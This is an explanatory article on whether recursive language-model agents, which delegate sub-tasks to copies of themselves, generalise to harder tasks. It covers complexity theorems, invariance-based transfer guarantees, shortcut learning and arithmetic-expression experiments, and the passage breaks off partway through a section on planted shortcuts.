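# Do recursive language-model agents generalise to tasks harder than those they were trained on?

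## What a recursive agent is, and how a task can be harder than its training

A recursive agent is a language model that can hand part of its task to a new copy of itself, wait for the copy's answer, and then continue. The copy can do the same, so a single request may produce a tree of copies. Researchers build such agents for two reasons. First, a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it tends to do worse as that text gets longer. Second, many tasks break into smaller tasks of much the same form. A model that has learned to split a task and solve the small pieces might therefore solve tasks far larger than any it was trained on, though this depends a good deal on what "larger" means.

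### From a loop to a tree

An ordinary language-model agent runs in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes an action, such as a line of code or a search query. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action and appends the result to the text. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or runs into a limit. The text has to fit into the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it can read at one time. Every step adds tokens, so a long enough task fills any window.

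A recursive agent can also delegate tasks to new instances of its own model. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) runs its model in a Python interpreter and gives it a function called launch_subagent. The parent writes a goal, and the harness starts a new instance of the model with that goal and an empty history. When the child finishes, the function returns its output as an ordinary value, which the parent's code can store or pass on. A parent can also launch several children at once and wait for all of them. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) formalises delegation as two operations, call and return. A call pauses the parent's context and makes the child's context active. A return adds only the child's answer to the parent's text, so a child may generate thousands of tokens on failed attempts and add only one line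 to the parent's context.

A crafting game makes this concrete. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, built a text-only game called TextCraft from the recipes of the video game Minecraft. Three of its recipes are enough here. Six dark oak planks and one stick make three dark oak signs, one dark oak log makes four dark oak planks, and two pieces of bamboo make four sticks. The player can pick up logs and bamboo directly but has to craft everything else. An agent that delegates at every opportunity would produce this execution tree:

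```
root: make a dark oak sign
├── parent: get 6 dark oak planks
│   └── leaf: fetch 2 dark oak logs
└── parent: get 1 stick
    └── leaf: fetch 2 bamboo
```

The root looks up the recipe for the sign, finds that it has neither ingredient, and starts a child for each. The planks child works out that six planks take two logs, starts a leaf to fetch them, crafts eight planks and reports back. The root then makes the sign. In total, five instances have run, and none has read the others' working.

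Crafting is more forgiving than research in one respect, because the parent gets the items a child makes, such as planks, as well as a message about them. The harness of Prasad and colleagues passes the current inventory to each new attempt, and in the version that Gandhi and colleagues use, children share their parent's inventory. In a research task, the parent gets only the message.

### Five meanings of "harder"

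Suppose an agent has trained on signs and other items of similar complexity. A test task can exceed that training in at least five ways:

1. It has more levels of decomposition. The target needs an ingredient that needs an ingredient, and so on further down than before.
2. It has a longer input. The sign is still a sign, but the recipe book now runs to a thousand pages.
3. It takes more steps in total. The order is for a sign, a fence and forty other items, none of them deep.
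4. It has harder leaf problems. Some single step, which nobody can usefully split, is more difficult than the single steps in training.
5. It has new kinds of sub-task. The logs belong to a villager who has to be talked into a trade, and the agent has only ever crafted.

The case for recursion is strongest when a task is harder because it has more levels. Suppose an agent trained on recipe trees of four to six levels is given one with nine. The root has never seen a nine-level item, but it only has to look up one recipe and delegate the ingredients, as it did for six-level items. Its children face at most eight levels, their children at most seven, and the next generation at most six, which is within the training range. This argument assumes that the model learned to split tasks the same way at any depth. It may instead have learned a shortcut, a simpler rule that fits every training task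 but fails elsewhere, such as "stop delegating after the fifth level".

Delegation lets a recursive agent take many more steps than any one instance has to read. If each instance takes at most *s* steps and starts at most *b* children, with *d* levels of delegation below the root, the tree can hold 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* instances and *s* times as many steps. Each instance still reads only its own goal, its own steps and at most *b* returned answers. Gandhi and colleagues set a limit of 25 steps per instance for crafting. With that limit, three children per instance and four levels of delegation would allow up to 121 instances and 3,025 steps. A single agent would have to fit all 3,025 steps in one context window or discard the older ones.

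Recursion helps with longer input only when the root can divide the text without reading it. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion cannot make an instance's context shorter than the input that instance has to read. If the root must read the whole recipe book before it can divide the work, delegation gains nothing. For very long transcripts, Gandhi and colleagues store the text as a variable in the interpreter, much as Zhang, Kraska and Khattab do in their Recursive Language Model (RLM) harness, and the root cuts off pieces for its children. This suits a search for one recipe better than a question that requires comparing every page with every other page.

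Recursion has no evident remedy for harder leaves, because delegation only moves the difficult step to another instance of the same model. Prasad and colleagues state that their method requires the model that executes sub-tasks to already perform the basic skills reliably. When it does, recursion can help it combine those skills. In one of their experiments, on the text-based household game ALFWorld, the prompt demonstrated only single skills, such as taking or heating an object. The model succeeded in 3.3% of games without decomposition and 41.7% with it.

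A fresh, short context probably makes any step easier by clearing away distractions. But it only restores the model to its performance on that step alone, so it doesn't help with a leaf that is too hard, meaning one the model fails even in isolation. Leaves can also go wrong through simple mistakes. A sample plan in the prompt that Prasad and colleagues wrote for TextCraft fetches one log and then runs the plank recipe twice, which requires two logs.

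New kinds of sub-task raise a similar problem. The argument about levels depends on each child's task looking like a smaller version of its parent's, and bargaining with a villager is not a smaller version of crafting. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments mostly concern sub-tasks that resemble the parent task, whereas real work often requires different kinds of sub-task, such as retrieval, verification or debugging. An agent may still handle an unfamiliar sub-task because the underlying model learned the skill in its earlier general training, but recursion would not explain that success.

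Tasks that are harder in one of these senses tend to be harder in the others. A deeper recipe also takes more steps, and it lengthens the input if the harness prints all the relevant recipes. A higher score on "harder" tasks therefore does not show which difficulty the agent overcame, unless the experimenters vary one at a time.

### Which depth, and which training

"Depth" can mean the depth of the training tasks, the depth at which the harness stops further delegation, or the depth that the test task needs. In the crafting experiments of Gandhi and colleagues, the training recipes are four to six levels deep and the hardest test recipes are seven to nine. The harness allows six levels of delegation during training and twelve during evaluation, but an agent may not use all of them. A claim that an agent generalises in depth should therefore rest on a comparison of the training tasks with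 the test tasks it solved, and preferably also on how deep its delegation trees went.

How many levels of delegation a recipe needs depends on how much the agent can do within one context. An agent that can make planks, stick and sign in one context needs no delegation, and one that fetches its own logs needs one level where the tree above has two. When Prasad and colleagues' system succeeded, it used an average depth of 1.9 on recipes of depth 2 and 2.8 on recipes of depth 3, under a cap of 4. They count an agent that never delegates as depth 1, so these averages correspond to 0.9 and 1.8 levels of delegation below the root, under a cap of 3. On average, the agent therefore used about one level fewer than the recipe had.

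Such off-by-one differences are common enough to cause confusion. In Yang and colleagues' formal definitions, depth 1 means no recursive calls, but in the introduction to the same paper it means one level of recursion.

Recursive agents also differ in whether the model was trained to recurse. Some researchers train a model to split tasks, brief children and use their answers. Others put a finished model in a recursive harness, with instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt. Strictly, only a model trained to recurse can generalise beyond its recursive training, because a prompted model has had none. For a prompted model, the nearest equivalent to that training is the depth of the worked examples. Good results from such a model are evidence that recursion helps, but weak evidence about transfer from easier to harder tasks. According to Gandhi and colleagues, most published systems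 are prompted, including the RLM work, apart from a small training experiment in it that used only the transcripts of root instances.

### Where the idea comes from

A recursive procedure calls itself on smaller inputs. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, sorts a list by sorting each half and then merging the two. A list of one item is already sorted, and merging two sorted lists correctly always produces a sorted list, so by induction the procedure works on lists of every length. People hope recursive agents will generalise in this way, but a language model is not guaranteed to solve the smallest case or to combine results correctly.

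Recursion entered the discussion of language-model training through AI safety. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification as a way to train systems on tasks too large for any person to perform or judge, such as designing a public transit system. The usual fallback is to optimise a measurable stand-in for the real goal, but they worried about what would happen if a strong optimiser pursued the stand-in. In iterated amplification, a person *H* breaks a question into sub-questions, copies of the current model *X* answer them, and *H* combines the answers into a reply to the original question. The model then trains to produce that reply directly. The improved *X* helps *H* with somewhat larger questions, and the cycle repeats. Many of the approaches in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced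 AI* (2020) build on this scheme.

Unlike a recursive agent, amplification uses decomposition only to generate training data. The finished model answers in one go and may work quite differently inside. Christiano and colleagues require the training questions to cover the sub-questions that arise along the way, as well as the questions people care about. The same condition applies to a recursive agent, and it isn't met when the agent encounters a new kind of sub-task.

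The first prompting systems to apply recursion at run time in roughly its present form date from 2023 and 2024. In one of them, ADaPT (November 2023), an executor first attempts the whole task. If it reports failure, a planner (the same model with a different prompt) writes a short plan, typically of three to five steps joined by AND or OR, and the procedure runs again on each step. With GPT-3.5, ADaPT solved 52% of TextCraft's test tasks, against 19% for ReAct, a plain agent loop. Both did worse on deeper recipes. Between depth 2 and depth 3, ADaPT's success rate fell from 78.2% to 38.7%, and ReAct's from 26.9% to 1.8%. The test set contained only eleven recipes of depth 4, too few for Prasad and colleagues to analyse.

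ADaPT also relied on the model to judge its own success. In a simulated online shop, that judgement overstated the true success rate by more than 30 percentage points, and the system stopped splitting tasks it had not finished.

*THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, May 2024) dropped the separate planner and gave every instance the same prompt, with worked examples at several depths. When the parent writes a special marker, it pauses, and a child starts from the last line the parent wrote. The parent gets back only what the child prints at the end. THREAD scored 93.5% on TextCraft with GPT-3.5, compared with 52.5% for ADaPT in the same comparison. With an identical prompt, it scored 92% using the small model Llama-3-8b but only 20% using the older Llama-2-7b. Some of that gap may come from the older model having trouble following the format, but the gap fits the view that a recursive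 harness cannot supply competence the model lacks. The TextCraft results pool all recipe depths, so they do not show how success changes as recipes deepen.

Schroeder and colleagues name the limited communication between parent and child as a limitation, since a child that sees only one line may miss something it needs. This can happen with the sign, because TextCraft also allows a player to make a stick from a plank. A child told only to get a stick can find eight planks in the inventory, but its instruction doesn't mention that the parent needs six of them. The child uses one, which leaves enough for the sign. Had the sign required all eight, the child would have reported success but left the parent one plank short.

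### What a fair test needs

A test of generalisation needs a level of difficulty that the agent never met in training, and a clear statement of what kind of difficulty it is. ADaPT and THREAD could not provide such a test because they did not train a model. Gandhi and colleagues generate recipes of any chosen depth and keep the deepest ones out of training, which lets them test generalisation to greater depth.

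The test also needs a single-agent baseline, in which the same model, with comparable training, attempts the same tasks without being able to delegate. Its context window must be large enough for the whole task. Otherwise the comparison shows only that recursion gets around a small window, which is useful but different from solving harder problems. In the crafting experiments of Gandhi and colleagues, for example, a single agent with an 8,000-token window solved none of the hardest tasks. With a window of 40,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in evaluation, which is more than any of the tasks requires, it solved 20% of them.

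Finally, a fair comparison has to account for computation, because a tree of agents does more work than one agent, and a single agent could use the same budget to retry the task. Prasad and colleagues counted calls to the model and found that ADaPT made roughly as many as two baselines that retry the whole task. Gandhi and colleagues gave their single agent up to 25 attempts and counted a crafting task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This favours the single agent, since it assumes that someone can reset the game after each failure. If the recursive agent still does better, extra attempts alone do not explain its lead.

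How a recursive agent compares with a single agent also depends on whether we measure steps, tokens or elapsed time. A single agent rereads its whole history at every step, so the tokens it processes grow roughly with the square of the number of steps, although caching avoids much of the repeated computation. A recursive agent spreads its steps over many short histories, so it can take more steps than the single agent and still process fewer tokens. It can also finish sooner if its children run in parallel, but if they have to wait for one another, it can easily be slower. A fair comparison therefore reports all three measures, because any one alone can make the wrong agent look better.

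## What has been proved about recursion and transfer

The case for recursive agents rests on two claims that mathematics can partly settle. The first, about computing power, is that a model can delegate to solve problems too large for a single context of the same size. The second, about learning, is that a model that has learned to solve a sub-task inside one problem will also solve it inside a bigger one.

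In the paper that formalised call and return, Yang and colleagues prove theorems about computing power. These strongly favour deep recursion but have little to do with training. An overlapping team, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), studies learning in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They set aside the advantage of a small context and ask whether a model learns a better rule when it sees less text. Their results bear directly on transfer but guarantee less than the title suggests.

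### Calls, returns and two kinds of space

Yang and colleagues describe a recursive computation as a stack of texts, one for each instance that has started but not finished. Only the top text is active. A call moves the sub-task's wording from the parent's text to the top of the stack, where it starts a new text. A return removes that text except for the answer. A return from the root ends the computation.

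In this basic version, the parent's text keeps the child's answer but not the question. The main theorem still holds under either of two changes: keeping the question in the parent's text as well, or letting every child also read the original problem.

Local space is the length of the longest text on the stack, and global space is the total length of all the texts. Suppose the agent making a dark oak sign has reached the leaf that fetches logs. The root's text is 900 tokens long, the text of the parent that makes planks is 600, and the leaf's is 300. Local space is 900 tokens and global space is 1,800. Only local space has to fit in the context window, since the agent can keep the suspended texts in ordinary storage until their children return.

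The theorems concern what a model can compute when its local space is at most *S*(*n*) (*S* for short), a function of the input length *n*, such as *n*². *S* is always at least *n*, so every instance has room for the whole input. In standard notation, TIME(*T*) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, can solve in *T* steps. SPACE(*S*) is the set of yes-or-no problems it can solve with *S* cells of memory. O(*S*) means "at most some constant times *S*".

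The language model in these proofs is an idealised transformer. It has a fixed size, always picks the same next token for the same text, and attends only to the highest-scoring positions. Only the precision of its arithmetic grows with the length of the context, and this growth is logarithmic.

### What each amount of delegation can compute

Without delegation, every token a model writes stays in its context, so a model with *S* tokens of context can write at most *S* tokens. It attends to at most *S* earlier tokens to write each one. The class of problems it can solve therefore lies between TIME(O(*S*)) and, ignoring logarithmic factors, TIME(*S*²).

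With unlimited levels of delegation, a recursive agent can solve every problem in TIME(2^O(*S*)) using O(*S*) local space. A single context would have to be exponentially longer to solve the same problems.

The proof is a recipe for splitting up any computation at all. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that sits over one cell, an internal state, and a table of rules. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head, and the table gives a new state, a symbol to write and a direction to move. Yang and colleagues replace a forward run of the machine with questions about its past:

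- What state was the machine in at step *t*? Ask for the state and the symbol under the head at step *t* − 1, then look up the rule.
- Where was the head at step *t*? Ask for its position, the state and the symbol at step *t* − 1, then apply the move.
- What did cell *p* hold at step *t*? Ask where the head was at step *t* − 1. If it was somewhere else, the cell has not changed, so ask the same question about step *t* − 1. If it was there, look up what the machine wrote.

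At step 0 the answers come straight from the input. Each instance needs the input, a step number, perhaps a cell number, and a few short answers from its children. The number one trillion has about 40 binary digits, so an instance needs barely more room to answer a question about the trillionth step than about the tenth. The exponential saving comes from this slow growth in the room each instance needs.

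Recursion saves context but can require a deep stack and much repeated work, as the paper acknowledges. A question about step *t* leads to a question about step *t* − 1, and so on down to zero, so the stack may grow as deep as the computation is long. A million-step computation can need about a million suspended texts. Different branches also repeat the same questions. The paper's bound on the number of calls grows like 4^*T* for a computation of *T* steps, and 4^20 is already about a trillion. Storing each answer for reuse, known as memoisation, reduces the total to 2^O(*S*), but the basic recursive model has nowhere to store answers.

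A second proof of the same theorem looks more like something an agent might do. It treats the problem as a game in which every unfinished position has two successors. Some positions win if either successor wins, and others only if both do. An instance receives one position, calls one child on each successor, combines the two answers and returns yes or no. Its context never holds more than one position and two answers, however long the game lasts. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed in 1981 that such games, with positions that fit in space O(*S*), can represent exactly the problems in TIME(2^O(*S*)).

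A recursive model with a fixed number of levels, however, can solve every problem in SPACE(*S*), and the proof uses only one level of delegation below the root. A child simulates a machine that solves the problem, one step at a time. When its text gets too long, the child returns the current contents of the machine's memory to the root as the beginning of a new call. The root completes that call, and a new child continues the simulation.

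This construction amounts to summarising. A single agent that periodically compresses its history and deletes the rest also reaches SPACE(*S*), and no method that works within one running text can do better. The number of tokens the construction generates is proportional to the number of steps it simulates, but it relies on the root deleting its earlier questions. If the root kept every question, its context would fill up with old summaries, and Yang and colleagues attach a caveat for that variant.

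| Way of working | Problems within reach at local space O(*S*) | If *S* is polynomial in *n* |
|---|---|---|
| One context, nothing deleted | TIME(O(*S*)), and at most about TIME(*S*²) | P |
| One context with summarising | SPACE(*S*) | PSPACE |
| Fixed number of levels | SPACE(*S*) | PSPACE |
| Unlimited levels | TIME(2^O(*S*)) | EXPTIME |

The last column gives the usual names for these classes when the context can grow as some power of the input length. P and EXPTIME are known to differ, so deep recursion is provably more powerful than a plain chain of thought. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE and EXPTIME also differ, but nobody has proved it. The claim in the paper's abstract that recursion "strictly" surpasses summarisation depends on this conjecture.

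For transfer, perhaps the most useful part of the theorem is that, for any given problem, one transformer of fixed size works at every input length and every depth. This means there is a single general rule for a learner to find. The proof also limits the idea of a leaf that is too hard, because in principle any computation splits into steps as simple as looking up a table entry. In practice, nobody would plan a research project in steps that small, so an agent has to work with coarser pieces, and some of those will be hard.

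### Why a richer harness adds no power

The basic recursive model is much simpler than the harnesses people build, which parse outputs, add instructions, run tools and call several different models. Yang and colleagues define a broad class of such systems, in which fixed controllers can edit their own stored text, query models or tools, and start more controllers on new pieces of text. One of their examples is a prover that writes a proof and passes it to a verifier. If the proof is incomplete, the verifier sends each missing piece back to the prover as a new goal.

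They prove that no system in this class can do more than call and return can, as long as each run stores at most *L* symbols. With unlimited levels, every such system stays within TIME(2^O(*L*)). There are only 2^O(*L*) texts of length up to *L*, and so only that many sub-tasks. One could list them all in a table and fill in the answers round by round, using answers already in the table wherever a run delegates. The number of rounds, the number of entries and the work per entry are each at most 2^O(*L*), so the total time is too.

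If the number of levels is fixed, a simulator can walk through the tree one branch at a time and keep one text per level. The total space is then a constant multiple of *L*, which puts the system in SPACE(O(*L*)).

Both limits assume that the tools are no more powerful than that, because a harness with a tool that solves a very hard problem can solve that problem too.

The theorem fits practical systems poorly because the bound *L* covers everything that a run stores, including program variables. When a harness keeps a long document in a Python variable, *L* is far larger than the model's context window. The theorem therefore compares harnesses with equal storage, whereas people who build harnesses usually want to compare those with equal context windows. For the same reason, it has little bearing on RLM-style systems, which are designed to handle inputs longer than the window.

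The theorem also treats each run as a fixed function from one text to another, but children that share an inventory or a folder of files can return different results for the same request at different times. This matters because a small controller with an unlimited notebook that it can reread and rewrite is a Turing machine, so an agent with such a notebook could in principle get past all the limits in the table without any recursion.

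The fixed-depth result applies, at least loosely, to agents with a cap on delegation. Gandhi and colleagues allow twelve levels at evaluation, so the stack holds at most thirteen texts. By the counting argument, such an agent has about as much memory as a single agent with thirteen times the storage and a perfect way of summarising. The two might not perform equally well, though, because real models may be much better at briefing a child than at compressing their own history without losing something important, and complexity theory doesn't cover that difference.

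### Why a full transcript costs little in distribution

The theorems on learning compare two learners trained on the same material. An example task, close to those in the experiments by Yang, Li and colleagues, is to evaluate add(double(2), square(2)) with arithmetic modulo 10. A recursive run computes double(2) = 4 in one child call and square(2) = 4 in another, then adds the results to get 8.

Every step of that run supplies a training example, in which a model predicts the next token. A chain-of-thought learner's input is the whole transcript up to that point, so while it works on square(2), its input also includes the outer expression and the finished calculation of double(2). A recursive learner's input is the active context, which contains only square(2). The runs and the correct next tokens are the same for both, so any difference in what they learn comes from the difference in their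 inputs.

The paper uses description length to predict which rule a learner will choose. It assigns every possible rule a binary code, with no code being the beginning of another, so at most 2^*k* rules can have a code of *k* bits or fewer. A transformer's code is a description of its architecture followed by a fixed number of bits for each learned parameter. The idealised learner picks the rule with the shortest code among those that agree with all the training data.

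Such a learner does well on new examples drawn from the same source as its training data. Suppose the true rule takes *k* bits and the learner has seen *m* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its error rate is at most

(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *m*.

The bound holds because a rule with error rate *p* agrees with all *m* examples with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, which shrinks quickly as *m* grows, and there are so few short rules that a bad one is unlikely to fit every example by luck. For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and *δ* = 0.01, the bound on the error rate is about 0.7%.

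The chain-of-thought learner has many more rules to choose from but doesn't need far more data, because the bound depends only on the length of the right rule, which is nearly the same in both settings. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any transformer that reads only the active context into one that reads the full transcript and gives the same predictions. The new transformer first identifies which calls are still open. It then adds a large penalty to the attention score of every token outside the active context, so those tokens have no influence.

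A token inside a call belongs to the parent's text until the call is complete, and to the child's text afterwards. The construction therefore keeps two versions of the internal state, one for each case. This adds a constant number of layers and multiplies the number of parameters by a constant, and neither constant depends on the task.

If that constant made the rule in our example twice as long, the bound would rise from 0.7% to 1.4%, and twice as many examples would bring it back to 0.7%. So hiding the rest of the transcript improves the in-distribution guarantee by at most a constant factor. Both figures are upper limits on error, so one learner may do better than the other in practice. In the paper's experiment, the recursive learner needed fewer examples at first, but chain of thought later caught up.

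### Invariance, and what it transfers

Two rules that give the same answers on every training transcript can give different answers on a new kind of transcript.

Yang and colleagues want a rule to be invariant. If *x* is a full transcript, Π(*x*) is its active context, the part visible to the recursive learner. A rule is invariant on the training data if it gives the same answer on any two transcripts with the same active context, provided that at least one of them occurred in training. A recursive model is automatically invariant because it never reads the rest of the transcript.

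The transfer guarantee is that a rule which is invariant and fits the training data exactly will also be correct on any new transcript whose visible part occurred in training. Invariance means the rule gives the same answer as it did in training, and that answer is still correct because the correct answer depends only on the visible part. For example, a model that has learned such a rule and computes square(2) correctly inside one expression will compute it correctly inside any other, at any depth and after any amount of earlier text.

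This supports part of the argument about levels in the crafting game. A child agent that gets six dark oak planks for a sign works exactly the same way when the sign is an ingredient of something larger. The guarantee is narrow, though.

It requires the visible text to match word for word, so "Get 6 dark oak planks" and "collect six dark oak planks" count as different contexts. In a small arithmetic language, the same contexts recur all the time. Agents that instruct their child agents in free-form English will rarely produce the same context twice, so they depend on the model's ordinary ability to treat similar requests alike.

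Taken strictly, the guarantee also never covers a whole new problem, because the root's context begins with the problem itself. If that text was never an active context in training, the guarantee doesn't cover the root's first step, and if it was, the training data already contained the complete solution. For example, a model trained on add(double(2), square(2)) might be given a longer expression that contains it. The guarantee covers the familiar part but not the root's decision to delegate it. If training stopped at recipe trees of six levels and the model is given one of nine, the top three levels depend on generalisation that these theorems don't address.

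The result also assumes that the correct answer to a sub-task depends only on the sub-task's description. This assumption fails for the child that makes a stick from a plank when the parent needs all the planks, because the right action then depends on something only the parent can see. Isolation keeps useful text from the child as well as misleading text, whereas a chain-of-thought agent at least has the missing information somewhere in its context.

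### How a shorter rule goes wrong

A learner that prefers short rules can learn a shortcut instead of the intended rule. Yang and colleagues give an example with strings of zeros and ones, where the intended rule accepts a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. If training covers only strings of up to four characters, the intended rule accepts just two of them, 01 and 0011. A rule that lists only those two strings may well be shorter than the intended rule, but it rejects every longer string that it should accept.

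The other example uses graphs with two marked points. In training, the points either lie on opposite sides of one ring or belong to two separate rings, and the learner has to recognise the opposite pairs. It can do this by checking only whether the points are connected, but that shortcut fails on test graphs where the points are connected but not opposite each other.

A full transcript offers many more opportunities of this kind. Suppose the training set consists of add(double(0), square(0)) and add(double(2), square(2)). Just before the model answers the second call, the relevant part of the transcript for the second expression is:

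```
finished call:  double(2) returns 4
active call:    square(2) returns ?
```

Doubling and squaring a number give the same result when the number is 0 or 2. A chain-of-thought learner can therefore fit all its training data on this step by copying the last returned value. In add(double(3), square(2)), copying gives 6 for the second call, where the right answer is 4. A recursive learner cannot learn this shortcut, because the finished call is not in its context.

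The main theorem on shortcuts generalises this. Let *f* be any rule that reads full transcripts and fits the training data, and let *g* be the shortest rule that reads only the visible part and fits the same data. If *f* is strictly shorter than *g*, then *f* is not invariant. That is, for at least one training transcript *x*, *f* answers correctly when given all of *x* but incorrectly when given only the visible part.

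The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that copying takes 5 bits and that the shortest rule that works from the active line alone takes 8. Assume that the copying rule is invariant.

1. Show it the active line alone. The visible part of that line is the line itself, so it matches the visible part of the full transcript. By invariance the rule must give the same answer as before, namely 4.
2. The same reasoning applies to every training transcript. The copying rule would then give the right answers from the active lines alone, which makes it a 5-bit rule for the visible text. But the shortest such rule takes 8 bits.

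So the assumption is false, and for some training transcript the rule must fail when given only the active line. The copying rule, for example, fails because an isolated line has no earlier result to copy. Strikingly, the learner answered this same sub-problem correctly during training, but cannot solve it without the text that surrounded it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A learner that reads the full transcript needs a rule that finds the active context as well as solving it. This extra length can lead it to choose a bad rule even when no shortcut is shorter than the correct rule for the active context alone. The paper constructs a small example with one training transcript. The correct rule takes 1 bit for a learner that sees only the active context and 3 bits for one that must find that context first. A rule that recognises the training transcript takes 2 bits, so the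 full-transcript learner picks this rule, which fails when the sub-problem appears alone.

If the chain-of-thought training data also includes every sub-problem on its own, the copying rule no longer fits the data, and a strict gap of the kind in the theorem cannot arise. This change would probably make a single agent more competitive with a recursive one. However, the learner may still choose a rule that works well on isolated sub-problems but badly in some other contexts.

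The theorem's practical importance is uncertain. It guarantees at least one failure, but there may be no others. It also doesn't show that a given task contains a shortcut, or that ordinary training by gradient descent favours rules with short descriptions, as the proof defines them. Yang and colleagues therefore also plant shortcuts in training transcripts and check whether models adopt them.

### What the proofs leave out

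Training may not find a good decomposition even when one exists. The theorems on computing power use a transformer whose behaviour at each step is specified by hand. In the theorems on learning, the training transcripts already contain the right calls in the right order, so the learner only has to imitate them. For most practical tasks, nobody has a program that could write such transcripts. Neither paper proves anything about an agent that has to work out for itself how to split a task. An agent that learns from success and failure alone might settle on a poor decomposition or never delegate at all.

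As Yang and colleagues state, the transfer guarantee does not extend to sub-problems that were absent from training. Isolation removes only the shortcuts that lie outside the active context. In the squaring example, a recursive learner that has seen only square(0) and square(2) can fit both by doubling the argument. It will then answer correctly in every expression whose only calls to square are those two, but it will return 6 for square(3) instead of 9. Whether it learns to square depends, as for any other learner, on the variety of its training examples and on which rules the model tends to prefer.

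Finally, the guarantee applies only to a model that fits its training data exactly. Trained models usually make a few mistakes even on familiar tasks, and because of invariance, a model that has learned a wrong value for one sub-problem will return that value wherever the sub-problem comes up. Each extra call also gives a real model another chance to make a mistake, whereas the idealised transformers in the proofs make none, even with a stack of a million texts. The parent has no access to the steps its child took to reach an answer.

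## Experiments with models trained on exact recursive solutions

A program can solve some tasks exactly. It can write out a complete recursive run in which every call, return and step in between is correct, and a language model can train on that text. If the model later fails on a larger task, the cause is not bad examples or a poor way of splitting the task, because the program supplies correct examples and determines the split. The remaining explanation is that the rule the model learned does not generalise to tasks of that size.

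In the experiments so far, models trained on exact recursive solutions generalise to much harder tasks when the individual contexts stay about as long as those in training, and probably generalise less well when the contexts grow. These experiments don't show whether a model would find a decomposition for itself, since none of the models had to.

### Arithmetic expressions that unfold

To test their theory of learning, Yang and colleagues built a small language of 21 functions on single digits, with whole-number results taken modulo 10. Eleven of the functions are one-step operations such as add and square. Seven are named combinations: sum_of_squares, for example, calls square twice and adds the results. The other three call themselves. One of these, accum_sum, adds up the numbers from its first argument down to 1. Leaving out the small calls for comparing, subtracting and adding, it runs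 like this:

```
accum_sum(3, 0)
└── accum_sum(2, 3)
    └── accum_sum(1, 5)
        └── accum_sum(0, 6)   returns 6
```

A written expression in this language never nests functions more than three deep, but its execution can go much deeper and fill thousands of tokens. The test tasks are harder because they take more steps and more levels of execution, while the questions stay short.

Yang and colleagues trained two six-layer transformers from scratch on the same expressions, one to use chain of thought and the other to use recursion. At test time, each model worked from its own output, and a small program managed the recursive model's stack.

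They capped the training data in two separate experiments. One kept only expressions whose transcripts ran to 595 tokens or fewer, and the other kept those whose stack reached a depth of at most 10, counting the root as depth 1. Training continued until both learners got at least 99% of unseen expressions below the cap right. On longer transcripts, they came apart:

| Transcript length, as a multiple of the cap | Recursive | Chain of thought |
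|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (within training range) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The chain-of-thought model loses a fifth of its accuracy just past the training cap, and from twice the cap onwards it does about as well as guessing a digit at random. The recursive model's accuracy barely changes up to two and a half times the cap.

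The recursive learner's accuracy stays high at every stack depth tested, up to more than twice the maximum used in training. Chain-of-thought accuracy falls steadily as the stack deepens, though less abruptly than it does with length. The depth test is the closest match in these experiments to the nine-level crafting recipe, and recursion does better on it.

Still, 10 was the highest of the five depth caps that Yang and colleagues tried. A model trained on only three levels would test the same claim more strictly.

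Pretrained models have similar trouble with depth when they reason in one text. *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* tested general-purpose language models on propositional logic formulas and found that they struggle with highly nested ones, even after supervised fine-tuning and with long chains of thought. Small errors spread through the nested reasoning and make the final answer wrong.

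The expression language suits recursion about as well as a task can. There are only 100 ways to add two digits and only 100 possible calls to accum_sum with digits as arguments, so a large training set will contain most of these calls many times. The invariance theorem requires that the active contexts in the test also occurred in training, and this condition therefore nearly holds for much of each run.

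### Why accuracy falls at the far end

In the length experiment, the recursive learner's accuracy drops to 76.4% on transcripts more than five times as long as the cap, partly because some of these runs need active contexts longer than any in training, where the longest had 115 tokens. When Yang and colleagues removed those runs, accuracy in this bin rose to 85.0%. In the depth experiment, no run needed an active context longer than the training maximum of 160 tokens, so that result concerns only the number of levels.

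The figures for the farthest bin, 76.4% and 9.7%, are rough. They match 55 and 7 correct answers out of 72, so this is probably the smallest length bin, which held 72 expressions. A sample of that size leaves an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way.

The failures that remain after the filter may simply result from the number of steps. A worked example in the paper takes 100 tokens and splits into 11 pieces of text, each produced in one active context. At that rate, a 3,000-token transcript would have about 330 pieces. If one piece in 2,000 went wrong and every mistake spoiled the answer, accuracy would be about 85%.

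Chain of thought's collapse on longer problems also has a plausible cause unrelated to shortcuts. These transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the text. When training transcripts stop at 595 tokens, the vectors for positions well beyond that get no useful training, and a 1,200-token test transcript depends on hundreds of them. The recursive model restarts at the first position with every call, so it nearly always uses positions covered in training.

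That is a real benefit of short contexts, but another way of encoding positions might narrow the gap. So we can't tell from the length results alone whether the chain-of-thought model learned a bad rule or just reached positions it hadn't seen in training.

### Planted shortcuts

To find out which rule the models had learned, Yang and colleagues added a false clue to the training data that always agreed with the right answer in training but not in the test. The clue appeared in the full transcript but never in the active context of the step that had to produce the answer. The test expressions used the same kinds of sub-expression as the training ones, so unfamiliar transcript lengths are unlikely to explain failures here.

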